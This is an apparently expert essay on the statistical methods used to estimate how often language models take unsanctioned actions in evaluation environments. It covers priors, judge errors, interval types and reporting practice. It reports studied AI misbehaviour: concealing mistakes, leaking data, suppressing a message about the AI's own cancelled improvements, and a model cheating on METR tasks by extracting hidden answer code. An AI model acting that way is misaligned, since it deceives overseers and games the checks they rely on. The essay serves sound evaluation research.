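*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* estimates preferences together with several imperfections in decision-making: discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action, and occasionally choosing at random. This joint model predicted held-out choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning. The design of a game can also help separate preferences from short-sightedness, which can't affect choices in the last round because no later rounds remain.

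### Hypotheses and auxiliary factors

*Jointly Modeling* deals with imperfections that its designers could list in advance. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, gives a more general account. It concerns abilities, but the reasoning carries over to propensities. In symbols,

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × Σ P(D | H, a) × P(a), summed over a

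H is a hypothesis about what produces the behaviour, D is the data, and a is the state of the auxiliary factors, which influence the behaviour independently of the property under study. The sum averages the likelihood over every possible state of those factors.

This averaging can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose that a model either never conceals its mistakes or conceals them in 30% of trials in which it notices that it could. In 20 trials, it conceals nothing. If it noticed the opportunity every time, this result is about 1,250 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. But if there is a 20% chance that the scenario is worded so that the model never notices, the result has a probability of about 20% under the second hypothesis, and the ratio falls to about five. Further trials of the same scenario can't raise the ratio above five, because they can't distinguish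 a model that never conceals its mistakes from one that never notices the opportunity. If the researcher rewrites the scenario to reduce that 20% chance to 2%, the limit rises to 50.

*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) warns that researchers studying abilities make a similar mistake when they overlook auxiliary factors that make a competent model fail. In propensity research, ability is itself an auxiliary factor.

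*A Bayesian epistemology* argues that behaviour is stronger evidence about people than about language models. Psychologists have well-founded expectations about how people solve problems and know a good deal about attention, motivation and working memory. Researchers know much less about the equivalents in language models, whose answers can depend on details such as formatting, so many hypotheses fit the same behaviour. The paper proposes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal representations and computations, as a remedy.

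That is a sound reason to want internal evidence, but the contrast with people seems overstated. Researchers can run a language model thousands of times and change one sentence at a time, which they can't do with a person, so experiments can make up for some of the missing background knowledge. And a researcher who finds an internal signal for "I could conceal this" still has to show that it means what it appears to mean, usually by checking it against behaviour.

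### When a behaviour is absent from one condition

Even when a parameter is identifiable, the data may constrain it so weakly that the estimate depends mostly on the prior. This happens when the behaviour never occurs in one of the conditions being compared.

Suppose a language model takes an unsanctioned action in 75 of 750 trials with a goal conflict and in none of 250 trials without one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the rate without a conflict is zero, so the estimated odds ratio is infinite. A Bayesian regression gives a finite estimate only because the prior makes extremely large effects improbable.

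Järviniemi and colleagues give each value of a factor a Normal(0, 1) prior. The difference between two values then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and 95% of the prior lies within 2.77 of zero. In odds ratios, this range runs from 1/16 to 16. Applying their priors to the invented data, and then changing the standard deviation of the prior on each value, gives approximately these results:

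| Prior standard deviation for each value | Estimated odds ratio | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 to 17 |
| 1 (the study's prior) | 22 | 6 to 110 |
| 3 | 240 | 14 to 20,000 |

The data rule out a small effect under all three priors, but the upper limit and the central estimate depend almost entirely on the prior. The estimate also depends on the number of trials. If the researcher ran 2,500 trials without a conflict and still never saw the behaviour, the study's prior would give an estimate of about 130 instead of 22, even though both observed rates would be unchanged.

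The rates are much less uncertain than the odds ratio. With a conflict, the rate is between about 8% and 12%. Without one, it is below 1.2% with 95% probability, assuming a uniform prior. These two figures are more informative than an odds ratio of 22.

The problem affects the large effects of goal conflict estimated for the three Claude 4.5 models in the email-drafting environment, where the behaviour almost never occurred without a conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues call the prior uninformative, which is fair when the behaviour is common under every condition, but not when it is this rare under one of them.

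They guarded against this problem when they compared strategic with non-strategic factors. For each language model, they calculated the probability that at least one of the regressions with factors fitted worse than the regression without any. They left out the six language models for which this probability exceeded 5%, and say that those results would largely have reflected their choice of priors. A similar check for each effect would be useful, because there can be plenty of data on a language model overall but none that constrains the estimate of one factor's effect in one environment.

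### Interactions and model fit

The regression also assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale, with no interactions between factors. Järviniemi and colleagues tested for a few interactions, such as whether action efficacy mattered more when the model had a stated goal, when there was no oversight, or under particular reasoning instructions. They found nothing significant and didn't look further. They expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects, harder to estimate, and likely to average out across environments.

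These interactions matter more than their expected size suggests, because instruction-following alone doesn't predict them. If a model acts to bring about an outcome, whether its action will work should affect its behaviour, and this effect should be largest when the model has a goal to serve.

The study had little power to detect an interaction between the presence of a goal and the efficacy of the unsanctioned action. The system prompt lacked a goal in 11% of trials, and the action was ineffective in 15%, so only 1.65% of trials combined the two. If the behaviour is about equally common in every combination, the standard error of the interaction is 3.2 times that of the main effect of efficacy. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take about ten times as many trials. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the effects are additive.

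Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose that making an action effective raises the rate of unsanctioned behaviour from 1% to 2% without a stated goal, and from 10% to 18% with one. Both changes roughly double the odds, so there is almost no interaction in log-odds. In percentage points, the effect is eight times as large when the model has a stated goal.

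A broader check compares the regression with the best possible prediction from the same information. For a few pairs of language model and environment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran a random subset of their configurations another 29 times each to estimate the true rate in each configuration, and therefore how much of the variation was predictable.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the behaviour is. Suppose half the configurations never produce the behaviour and half produce it 40% of the time. The entropy per trial is 0.50 nats if we know only the overall rate of 20%, and it averages 0.34 nats if we know the configuration. The configuration therefore explains 0.16 nats, and the remaining 0.34 is randomness in the model's output.

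A regression on the 12 factors and secondary details of the scenarios explained, on average, roughly half of the explainable entropy. The standard regression, which used only the 12 factors, often explained much less. These figures are rough, and error in estimating the entropy pushed one pair above the maximum possible 100%.

The variation that the larger regression didn't explain must come from interactions or from details it didn't include. Järviniemi and colleagues identify one such detail in the environment where a model reviews transcripts for cheating. A random seed determined which transcripts the model saw, and this selection strongly affected gpt-oss-120b's behaviour.

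Because the researchers drew the factors independently, a poor fit doesn't by itself create false effects, but it does make each estimate an average over the conditions in the study. If threats influence a model only when it has a stated goal, the estimated effect of a threat applies to a setting where 89% of system prompts state a goal.

Comparing strategic and non-strategic factors is also complicated by the non-strategic regression having more parameters. Judging by the number of values each factor takes, the strategic factors have 13 free parameters and the non-strategic factors have 28. The Akaike information criterion, a common correction, subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each parameter. In the earlier example, the strategic factors improved the log-likelihood by 60, the non-strategic ones by 50, and all of them together by 100. The correction reduces these improvements to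 47, 22 and 59, which raises the strategic share from 55% to 71%. If the improvements had been ten times as large, the share would rise only to 56%.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a related Bayesian correction, which penalises parameters less if the prior restrains them. They expect it to make mostly minor changes, with larger ones for language models whose behaviour the factors explain poorly. The arithmetic supports their expectation of larger changes for these models, but the changes will generally be minor only if the improvements in log-likelihood are well into the hundreds.

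Researchers approximate the posterior by simulation, usually running several simulations to see whether they agree. For some of the study's regressions, the four runs disagreed, and the researchers discarded the ones with lower likelihood. This is less serious than it looks, because the posterior of a logistic regression with normal priors has only one peak, so the discarded runs had probably got stuck. With a more complicated statistical model, discarding runs could hide an alternative explanation.

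### Dropping the ambiguous environments

The choice of environments turned out to matter more than most of these statistical details. Järviniemi and colleagues single out four in which "unsanctioned" may be the wrong description:

- In one of the leaking scenarios, the company appears to be spying on a competitor, and the model can report this to someone who claims to be from the Department of Justice. A well-meaning model might do so.
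- In the email-drafting scenario, the models often ask for confirmation instead of sending the email.
- The spam filter may take a report about an AI copying itself for actual spam or a system test.
- In the transcript review, many models failed to read all the transcripts, so they may have recommended deployment without having seen the cheating.

Repeating the analysis without these four barely changed most effects, but the effects of goal instruction and goal conflict became much smaller in the two more capable groups of models. The strategic factors also explained a smaller share of behaviour in those groups. Results for the two less capable groups hardly changed, and the effects in individual environments were as consistent in direction as before.

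The change in the goal-conflict effect must come from the leaking and email-drafting scenarios, since the spam filter and transcript review had no goal conflict. In the published counts, all 532 cases of unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Opus 4.5 come from two environments, with 344 from drafting emails and 188 from one of the email-handling scenarios. Without the email-drafting environment, any claim about this model's sensitivity to goal conflict would depend on a single scenario.

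This seriously weakens the evidence for the study's most consistent trend, that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict. The trend might still be real, but it depends on whether a request for clarification counts as misconduct, and more data cannot settle that question.

The filter also leaves in some ambiguous cases. Confusion may explain some of the cases in two environments, which together produced 45% of all cases in the study. Järviniemi and colleagues dropped one of these, the transcript review, but kept the other, in which a security analyst has to flag an incorrect automated decision. The one they kept accounts for about two fifths of the cases that remain after the filter. Refitting the regression six times, leaving out a different environment each time, would show how much the results depend on each one without anyone having to judge which are ambiguous.

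### The judge as part of the statistical model

A researcher who treats a judge's labels as facts assumes that the judge makes no errors, or that its errors cancel out. For rare behaviour they don't cancel. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of innocent trials that it clears. Suppose the true rate is 1%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 98%, so the judge wrongly flags 2% of innocent trials. The observed rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged trials are false alarms. At a true rate of 20%, the observed rate would be 19.6%, which is nearly correct.

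Judge errors also distort the estimated effects of factors. If a threat raises the true rate from 1% to 4%, the odds ratio is 4.1. With this judge, the observed rate would rise from 2.9% to 5.5%, an odds ratio of only 2.0. Judge errors can also overstate an effect if the threat influences the judge. If the threat has no effect on the model but its menacing language doubles the judge's false-alarm rate to 4%, the observed rate rises from 2.9% to 4.9%, an apparent odds ratio of 1.7.

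Solving the relation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected estimate is 0.0088/0.88, which recovers the original 1%. In practice, researchers must estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled transcripts, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this and calculate a confidence interval. For rare behaviour, this can require an impractical amount of labelling. With 200 labelled transcripts that don't contain the behaviour, the corrected estimate of 1% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points from uncertainty in the specificity alone. Reducing this to 0.1 points would require about 25,000 such transcripts.

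Capable judges can have the same problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs, but wrongly labelled 3 of the 94 other pairs as similar. Those three errors are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. If this judge flagged 3% of trials in a propensity study, correcting for its observed error rates would give an estimate slightly below zero.

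The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same outside the labelled set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse a judge's measured error rates for other language models only if this assumption holds. The assumption is risky in propensity research because some models state their intentions openly and others are harder to read.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that if the judge flags nothing, the result can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. The earlier bound of 0.5%, from 600 trials without an occurrence, assumed that the judge catches every real case. If it catches only a fifth of them, the bound is about 2.5%, and if the fraction it catches is unknown, the trials give no bound.

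Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, put the judge into the regression. In the simplest version, a score depends on who produced the answer and who graded it:

score on the latent scale = intercept + effect of the grader + effect of the language model

The grader's effect shows whether the judge is harsher or more lenient than a human. An extra term for each combination of grader and language model can reveal a judge that favours its own developer's models. A hierarchical version treats several judges as draws from one distribution and several human graders as draws from another, then compares the means of the two distributions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, the advantage is that one analysis can both assess the judge and answer the main research question.

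The framework also helps to explain disagreement between graders. In one example, an ordinary measure of agreement was below zero, which would usually suggest unreliable grades. The regression showed that people gave consistently higher scores than the automated judges, and agreement was much better after Dubois and colleagues removed these constant differences. All their examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but don't measure how biased real judges are.

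A constant grader effect describes grading errors poorly when the behaviour is rare. The judge in the example above nearly triples the measured odds when the true rate is 1% and leaves them almost unchanged when it is 20%. A regression for rare behaviour should therefore include the grader's sensitivity and specificity directly, or at least let the grader's effect vary with the situation.

Järviniemi and colleagues used GPT-5 as the only judge and don't report its error rates. In the spam-filter environment, GPT-5 flagged none of Llama 4 Scout's 3,611 trials, so its false-alarm rate there is very probably below 0.1%. The behaviour in that environment is easy to recognise, since the model being tested either marks a particular email as spam or doesn't. This result doesn't show how often GPT-5 misses the behaviour when it occurs.

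Unfinished runs could also bias an estimate of a low rate if the behaviour itself tended to cause failures. About 6% of the study's runs failed. The researchers traced over 95% of the recorded errors to outside infrastructure and concluded that most of these runs had failed before the model produced any output.

Even when everyone agrees on what a model did, it can be hard to decide what should count. In one capability measurement, METR (2026) estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

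| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The interval for the standard method, which counts cheating as failure, contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for the limited number of tasks and attempts under one scoring rule, but not for uncertainty about which rule to use. Intervals around a rate of unsanctioned behaviour have the same limitation.

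### Prediction in new environments

These checks can show that a result is fragile without identifying the correct explanation of the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call it a "grand challenge" to make theories of AI motivation testable by experiment, for example by giving an explicit account of a model's beliefs and aims that predicts its behaviour in held-out environments.

Suppose one theory is that a model acts for the sake of consequences, and it predicts unsanctioned behaviour in 20% of trials if the action would work and 5% if it wouldn't. A rival theory is that the model responds to whatever is prominent in the story, and it predicts 12.5% in both cases. In a new environment, the model shows unsanctioned behaviour in 40 of 200 trials where the action would work and 10 of 200 where it wouldn't. These data are about 55,000 times as probable under the first theory as under the rival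 (a log-likelihood difference of 10.9). The rival theory has clearly failed in this environment, but a theory of the model's general motives has to predict its behaviour in many environments.

The test is informative only if the held-out environments are well chosen. A new variant of a familiar scenario is too easy to predict, and an environment where the theories agree can't separate them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest studying more ambiguous or lower-stakes actions, which are more common. Each action would be weaker evidence of misalignment, but there would be enough of them to compare explanations. Working out what each theory predicts in hundreds of scenarios would be slow for people, so the researchers propose using language models for that as well.

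*Jointly Modeling* provides some evidence that this approach can work. It used three games about shared resources and public goods. Preferences inferred from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict play, but a statistical model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. Predicting play in a different game is harder than predicting more choices in the same one. It is still much easier than predicting behaviour in an office scenario, because all three games involve the same four considerations: one's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

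Accurate prediction isn't enough to establish a motive. A language model trained on thousands of transcripts might predict a system's behaviour better than any explicit theory without explaining why the behaviour occurs. A developer could use such a predictor to anticipate what the system will do, but not to determine whether it seeks power as a means to other goals.

Researchers can also reasonably report raw observations and leave motives out. Their informal understanding of language models is often much richer than any regression they can write down, and a coefficient from a crude statistical model can look more informative than it is. In the email-drafting environment, a reader learns more from a transcript in which Claude asks whether to go ahead than from a large odds ratio for goal conflict.

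Raw observations also depend on assumptions, since somebody chose the scenarios and wrote the judge's instructions. Readers have to generalise from the observations to predict anything, and a reader who does this informally is using a model that nobody else can check. For now, it is sensible to publish both the raw observations and the model-based estimates, with the transcripts and counts for every combination of conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues released their code and transcripts, so anyone who thinks that asking for clarification is acceptable can relabel the trials where the model did so and refit the regression.

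## Reporting uncertainty about the latent quantity

The counts that Järviniemi and colleagues released also show how much an error bar depends on what it is meant to cover. An interval describes how uncertain an estimate is under some imagined repetition of the study. The interval differs depending on whether researchers imagine rerunning the same prompts, writing new prompts of the same kind, building new environments, or analysing the data with another defensible statistical model.

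### One data set, five intervals

Claude Sonnet 4 is a convenient example because it showed unsanctioned behaviour at least 128 times in each of the 11 environments. Its rates range from 3% in one of the environments where it reviews security alerts to 83% in the email scenario where it can ignore an alert. Their unweighted average is 24.1%. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

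| What researchers repeat | Estimated average | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same prompts | 24.1% | 23.8% to 24.5% |
| New prompts in the same 11 environments | 24.1% | 23.7% to 24.6% |
| New environments like the 11 | 24.1% | 11% to 45% |
| New environments, with the four ambiguous ones excluded | 23.1% | 6% to 60% |
| New scenarios, with the same exclusion | 26.1% | 2% to 85% |

The first row assumes that prompts account for 30% of the variance within an environment. This figure is a guess, because nearly every trial used a different combination of settings and the counts therefore don't show how much of the variation comes from the prompts and how much from randomness in the model's output.

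The second row needs no such guess, because its standard error follows from the rate and the number of trials in each environment.

For the third row, the data are the 11 rates. Their standard deviation is 26 points, so their average has a standard error of 26/√11, or 7.9 points, equivalent to 0.43 in log-odds. The interval extends 2.23 standard errors each way instead of 1.96 because 11 rates give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Running a hundred times as many trials per rate would leave the interval almost unchanged.

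The last two rows leave out four environments in which Järviniemi and colleagues consider the "unsanctioned" label debatable, a choice as defensible as keeping them. The remaining seven environments are variations on only three scenarios, so the last row uses one average per scenario. The choice of scale also matters, since working in percentage points instead of log-odds would give 7% to 42% in the third row.

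All these intervals are for an average. For the rate in a single new environment, a normal distribution fitted to the 11 log-odds gives a range from 0.5% to 89%. "New environments" here means ones that researchers have written and tuned in the same way, not ordinary use.

The posterior from the study's main regression corresponds to the second row, because the regression treats the environments as fixed. A hierarchical model that treats them as draws from a wider population can produce something like the third row. But no posterior from a single statistical model includes the differences between the last three rows, because the researcher decides which environments to exclude and how to group the rest before fitting the model. Averaging over several statistical models helps only when the researcher can tell from the data which one predicts better.

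*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) builds a similar hierarchy of scenarios, instances and samples, and carries the uncertainty from each level to the next. It separates variation between runs of the same task (execution noise) from differences between tasks. This separation affects both the width of an interval and the estimated chance that a behaviour appears over repeated runs of a prompt. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 10% of trials. If every prompt has a rate of 10%, ten runs of a prompt have a 65% chance of producing the behaviour at least once. If a tenth of the prompts always produce it and the rest never do, the chance for a randomly chosen prompt is 10%.

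### Credible, confidence and bootstrap intervals

A 95% credible interval contains the unknown quantity with 95% probability, given the statistical model and the prior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, which says less about any one interval. For example, a procedure that returned "0% to 100%" in 95% of experiments and an empty range in the rest would qualify, even though the first range always contains the true value and the second never does. A bootstrap interval, usually the middle 95% of the estimates from resampled data, is an approximate confidence interval.

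With plenty of data on one prompt, confidence, credible and bootstrap intervals nearly coincide. If a behaviour occurs in 100 of 1,000 trials, the standard confidence interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%, the credible interval under a uniform prior from 8.3% to 12.0%, and the bootstrap interval from about 8.2% to 11.9%.

The unit of resampling makes a much larger difference. Resampling Sonnet 4's individual trials gives an interval of less than one point around its pooled rate of 22.2%. Resampling whole environments gives an interval of roughly 11% to 40% for the average of the 11 environment rates. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* similarly finds that simple intervals and an item-level bootstrap are both misleading when they ignore groups. The environment bootstrap interval is still narrower than the one in the third row of the table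 because it doesn't account for there being only 11 environments.

Credible intervals also come in two common kinds. Järviniemi and colleagues use equal-tailed intervals, which leave 2.5% of the probability on each side. Luettgau and colleagues mostly use the highest posterior density interval (HPDI), the narrowest range that contains 95% of the probability. For a model that never deletes a protected file in 600 trials, a uniform prior gives an equal-tailed interval from 0.004% to 0.61% and an HPDI from 0% to 0.50%. The equal-tailed interval is a poor choice here because it excludes zero, where the posterior density is highest. Its advantage is that converting it from log-odds to percentages gives the same interval as calculating it in percentages, which is not true of an HPDI.

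### Overlapping intervals

Luettgau and colleagues propose a rule for comparing two language models by their HPDIs. If the intervals don't overlap, the models perform differently. If they overlap partially, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the models perform equivalently. They present this last criterion as a major advantage over significance tests, which can't support a conclusion of no difference.

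The rule for equivalence doesn't work. Suppose model A shows a behaviour in 100 of 1,000 trials and model B in 2 of 10. With uniform priors, the HPDIs are about 8% to 12% for A and 4% to 48% for B. A's interval lies inside B's, so the models count as equivalent. But B's rate could be from about 4 points lower than A's to 42 points higher, and there is only about a 21% chance that the two rates are within 5 points of each other. Less data would make equivalence even easier to establish. If B had one trial and didn't show the behaviour, its interval would run from 0% to 78%, which also contains A's.

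The rule can also miss equivalence when the evidence for it is good. If two models show the behaviour in 1,000 and 1,040 of 10,000 trials each, their intervals overlap only partially, so the result counts as inconclusive. Yet the difference in their rates is between −0.4 and 1.2 percentage points with 95% probability, which is small enough for most purposes.

The remedy is to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then calculate the posterior probability that the true difference is smaller. This requires no new software, because HiBayES already produces thousands of posterior draws. The researcher subtracts one model's rate from the other's in each draw and calculates the fraction of draws in which the result falls within the chosen margin.

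Partial overlap doesn't rule out a difference either. Suppose two models show a behaviour in 10 of 100 and 20 of 100 trials. Their credible intervals, 5.6% to 17.4% and 13.3% to 28.9%, overlap. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05

so the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. With uniform priors, the probability that the second model has the higher rate is about 97.5%.

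Two estimates can differ by more than the margin of error for their difference even when their separate intervals overlap, because independent errors partly cancel. If each estimate has a margin of w, the intervals overlap until the estimates are 2w apart, but the margin for the difference is √2 × w, or about 1.4w.

When both models are run on the same prompts, the comparison should use the difference on each prompt. Suppose each model ran once on the same 100 prompts, and the first showed the behaviour on 10 and the second on 20. If the first model's 10 prompts are all among the second model's 20, the standard error of the difference falls to 3 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. If the two sets of prompts don't overlap, the interval runs from −0.6 to 20.6 points. Readers can't tell these cases apart from two separate rates with error bars.

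### Deciding whether a rate exceeds a limit

A developer may need to know whether a rate is above some limit. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which a score above 25% is a cause for concern. A score of 75% is clearly above the limit, but it would be odd to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues criticise safety frameworks that set exact limits without a rule for uncertain estimates.

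The posterior probability that the true rate exceeds the limit changes smoothly with the number of occurrences. In 1,000 independent trials with a uniform prior, 249 occurrences give a 48% probability that the true rate is above the 25% limit, and 251 give 54%. Both results warrant the same response, probably collecting more data.

A decision also depends on how bad each of the two possible errors is. If approving a model above the limit is nine times as bad as rejecting one below it, the developer should reject whenever the probability of exceeding the limit is over 10%. An observed rate of 23% in 1,000 trials gives a probability of about 7%, so the model passes. An observed rate of 24% gives a probability of about 24%, so the model fails even though the point estimate is under the limit.

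This probability depends as much as an interval does on whether a repetition would use the same environments or new ones. The probability that Sonnet 4's average exceeds 25% is below 0.01% for the same 11 environments, but about 46% for new environments like them. A developer who quoted the smaller figure as evidence about new situations would be badly wrong, even though the figure was calculated correctly.

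### Signs that an estimate is unreliable

Some published estimates have standard errors large enough to show that they are unreliable. On a scale whose rubric runs from −3 to 3, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report a level of −13.68, with a standard error of 393.09, for OpenAI's o1 when prompted to be extremely reluctant to answer. In a footnote, they call this an "unidentified fit" and note that excluding it raises the correlation between prompted and estimated levels from 0.72 to above 0.95.

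This can happen when a model fails every question. Moving the estimated level further outside the acceptable ranges then always improves the fit, so no best value exists and the search stops at an arbitrary point. The pseudo-R², which measures fit, is 1.00 here, the best possible value, so a researcher who checked only the fit would miss the problem.

Less extreme cases are easier to miss. The main text describes o1 as leaning introverted without a system prompt, based on an estimate of −0.94. An appendix gives this estimate a standard error of 1.96 and a pseudo-R² of 0.00, so the data are compatible with a clearly extraverted model. Four other estimates also have a standard error of exactly 1.96. Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error, so these five values may be margins based on a default standard error of 1.

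An estimate with a small standard error can also be unreliable. The appendix gives a risk aversion of −1.34 ± 0.02 for both GPT-4o and o1, with a neutral prompt and with none. All four estimates have a pseudo-R² of −0.03, so they fit worse than the baseline. The standard error measures how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of the estimate, and the likelihood can fall sharply around a false peak. Four identical values from two models suggest that the search stopped at the same false peak each time.

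In a Bayesian analysis, the prior can conceal a similar lack of information by keeping the estimate within a plausible range. When Järviniemi and colleagues reported how much of the explanation belongs to strategic factors, they left out six language models because there was too little information. The strategic share is a ratio, which is unstable when both numbers are small. If strategic factors alone improved the log-likelihood by 0.6, non-strategic factors alone worsened it by 0.4, and all of them together improved it by 0.5, the strategic share would be 150%. Omitting such cases and giving the reason is good practice. But the omitted models probably include some that rarely misbehaved, so the published range of shares mainly describes models that misbehaved often enough to study.

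Chains, the simulation runs that approximate a posterior, need their own checks. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking that there are almost no divergences, which are numerical failures in the simulation, and that the chains produce many effectively independent draws. They also recommend checking that R̂, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, is close to 1.

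Järviniemi and colleagues discarded the chains with lower likelihood. This was probably harmless for their regression but would be dangerous for a trait scale, whose posterior can have several peaks. Suppose that levels of 2 and −2 both explain a model's failures, and that two chains settle at each level with a standard deviation of 0.2. R̂ is then about 12, a clear warning that the chains disagree. If the researcher discards the two chains at −2 because their log-likelihood is lower by 1, R̂ falls to 1.00 and the researcher reports a level of 2.0 ± 0.2. But if the peaks are equally wide and the prior density is the same at both, the discarded level still has a 27% probability.

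Likelihood is also the wrong criterion for choosing between peaks, because a peak's probability depends on its width and the prior as well as its height. If one of two peaks is twice as high as the other but a fifth as wide, it contains less than a third of the total probability. It would be better to report both solutions or collect data that distinguish them.

MCMC chains can converge to the same posterior even when it comes mostly from the prior, so researchers should also refit the statistical model with a wider and a narrower prior.

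### Reporting practice in two studies of 2026

Järviniemi et al. and Romero-Alvarado et al. both published their code and more detail than a summary table requires, but readers can recompute much more from the Järviniemi study.

| Information | Järviniemi and colleagues | Romero-Alvarado and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts | Trials and occurrences for each model and environment | Questions per trait, but not the number each model answered correctly |
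| Uncertainty | Intervals for the effects of factors, but not for the rates in the table of counts | Standard errors in an appendix, but not in the main summary |
| Choice of prompts | Probability of each value of each factor | Sample questions and one full system prompt, with the rest available through the code |
| Scoring errors | No error rate for GPT-5 as judge | No error rate for GPT-4.1, which extracted the answers and assigned the intervals |

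The counts matter because very different data can round to the same percentage. In the table from Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a rate of "0%" (9 of 1,971) for reviewing transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of "0%" (0 of 182) for suppressing a message about cancelled improvements to the AI. Haiku's rate is almost certainly between 0.2% and 0.9%, whereas Opus's could be as high as 1.6%, the 95% upper bound under a uniform prior.

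Both studies omit the error rates, which is a serious gap. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues calculate their standard errors as if the acceptable range for each question were exact, although GPT-4.1 assigned it. If GPT-4.1 systematically set the ranges too wide, the standard errors would not reflect the resulting error in the estimated levels.

When reasonable people could score the same trials differently, the clearest approach is to report an estimate for each scoring rule, as METR did with its three ways of scoring cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

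### What a reader needs to recompute an estimate

To let someone else reproduce a behavioural rate and test its assumptions, a report should include:

- the number of trials and occurrences for each model, environment and combination of conditions, with labels that identify repeated runs of one prompt;
- the number of failed or excluded runs, and the reasons for excluding them;
- the prompts, how the researchers chose or tuned them, and the probability of drawing each setting;
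- the model version and sampling settings (Järviniemi and colleagues used a temperature of 1, the setting that controls randomness, for every model);
- the scoring instructions, the judge's version, and the counts of its correct and incorrect labels on transcripts that people have also labelled, separately for each condition if possible;
- the equation, the priors, any weights, the results of the convergence checks, and the repetition that the interval is meant to cover.

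Reporting the rate of misbehaviour in each setting lets a reader calculate the overall rate for a different mix of situations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of trials with a goal conflict and 2% of trials without one. A study with conflicts in three quarters of its trials would report an overall rate of 6.5%. A developer who expects conflicts in 1% of conversations can calculate a rate of about 2.1% from the two separate rates, but not from the 6.5% alone.
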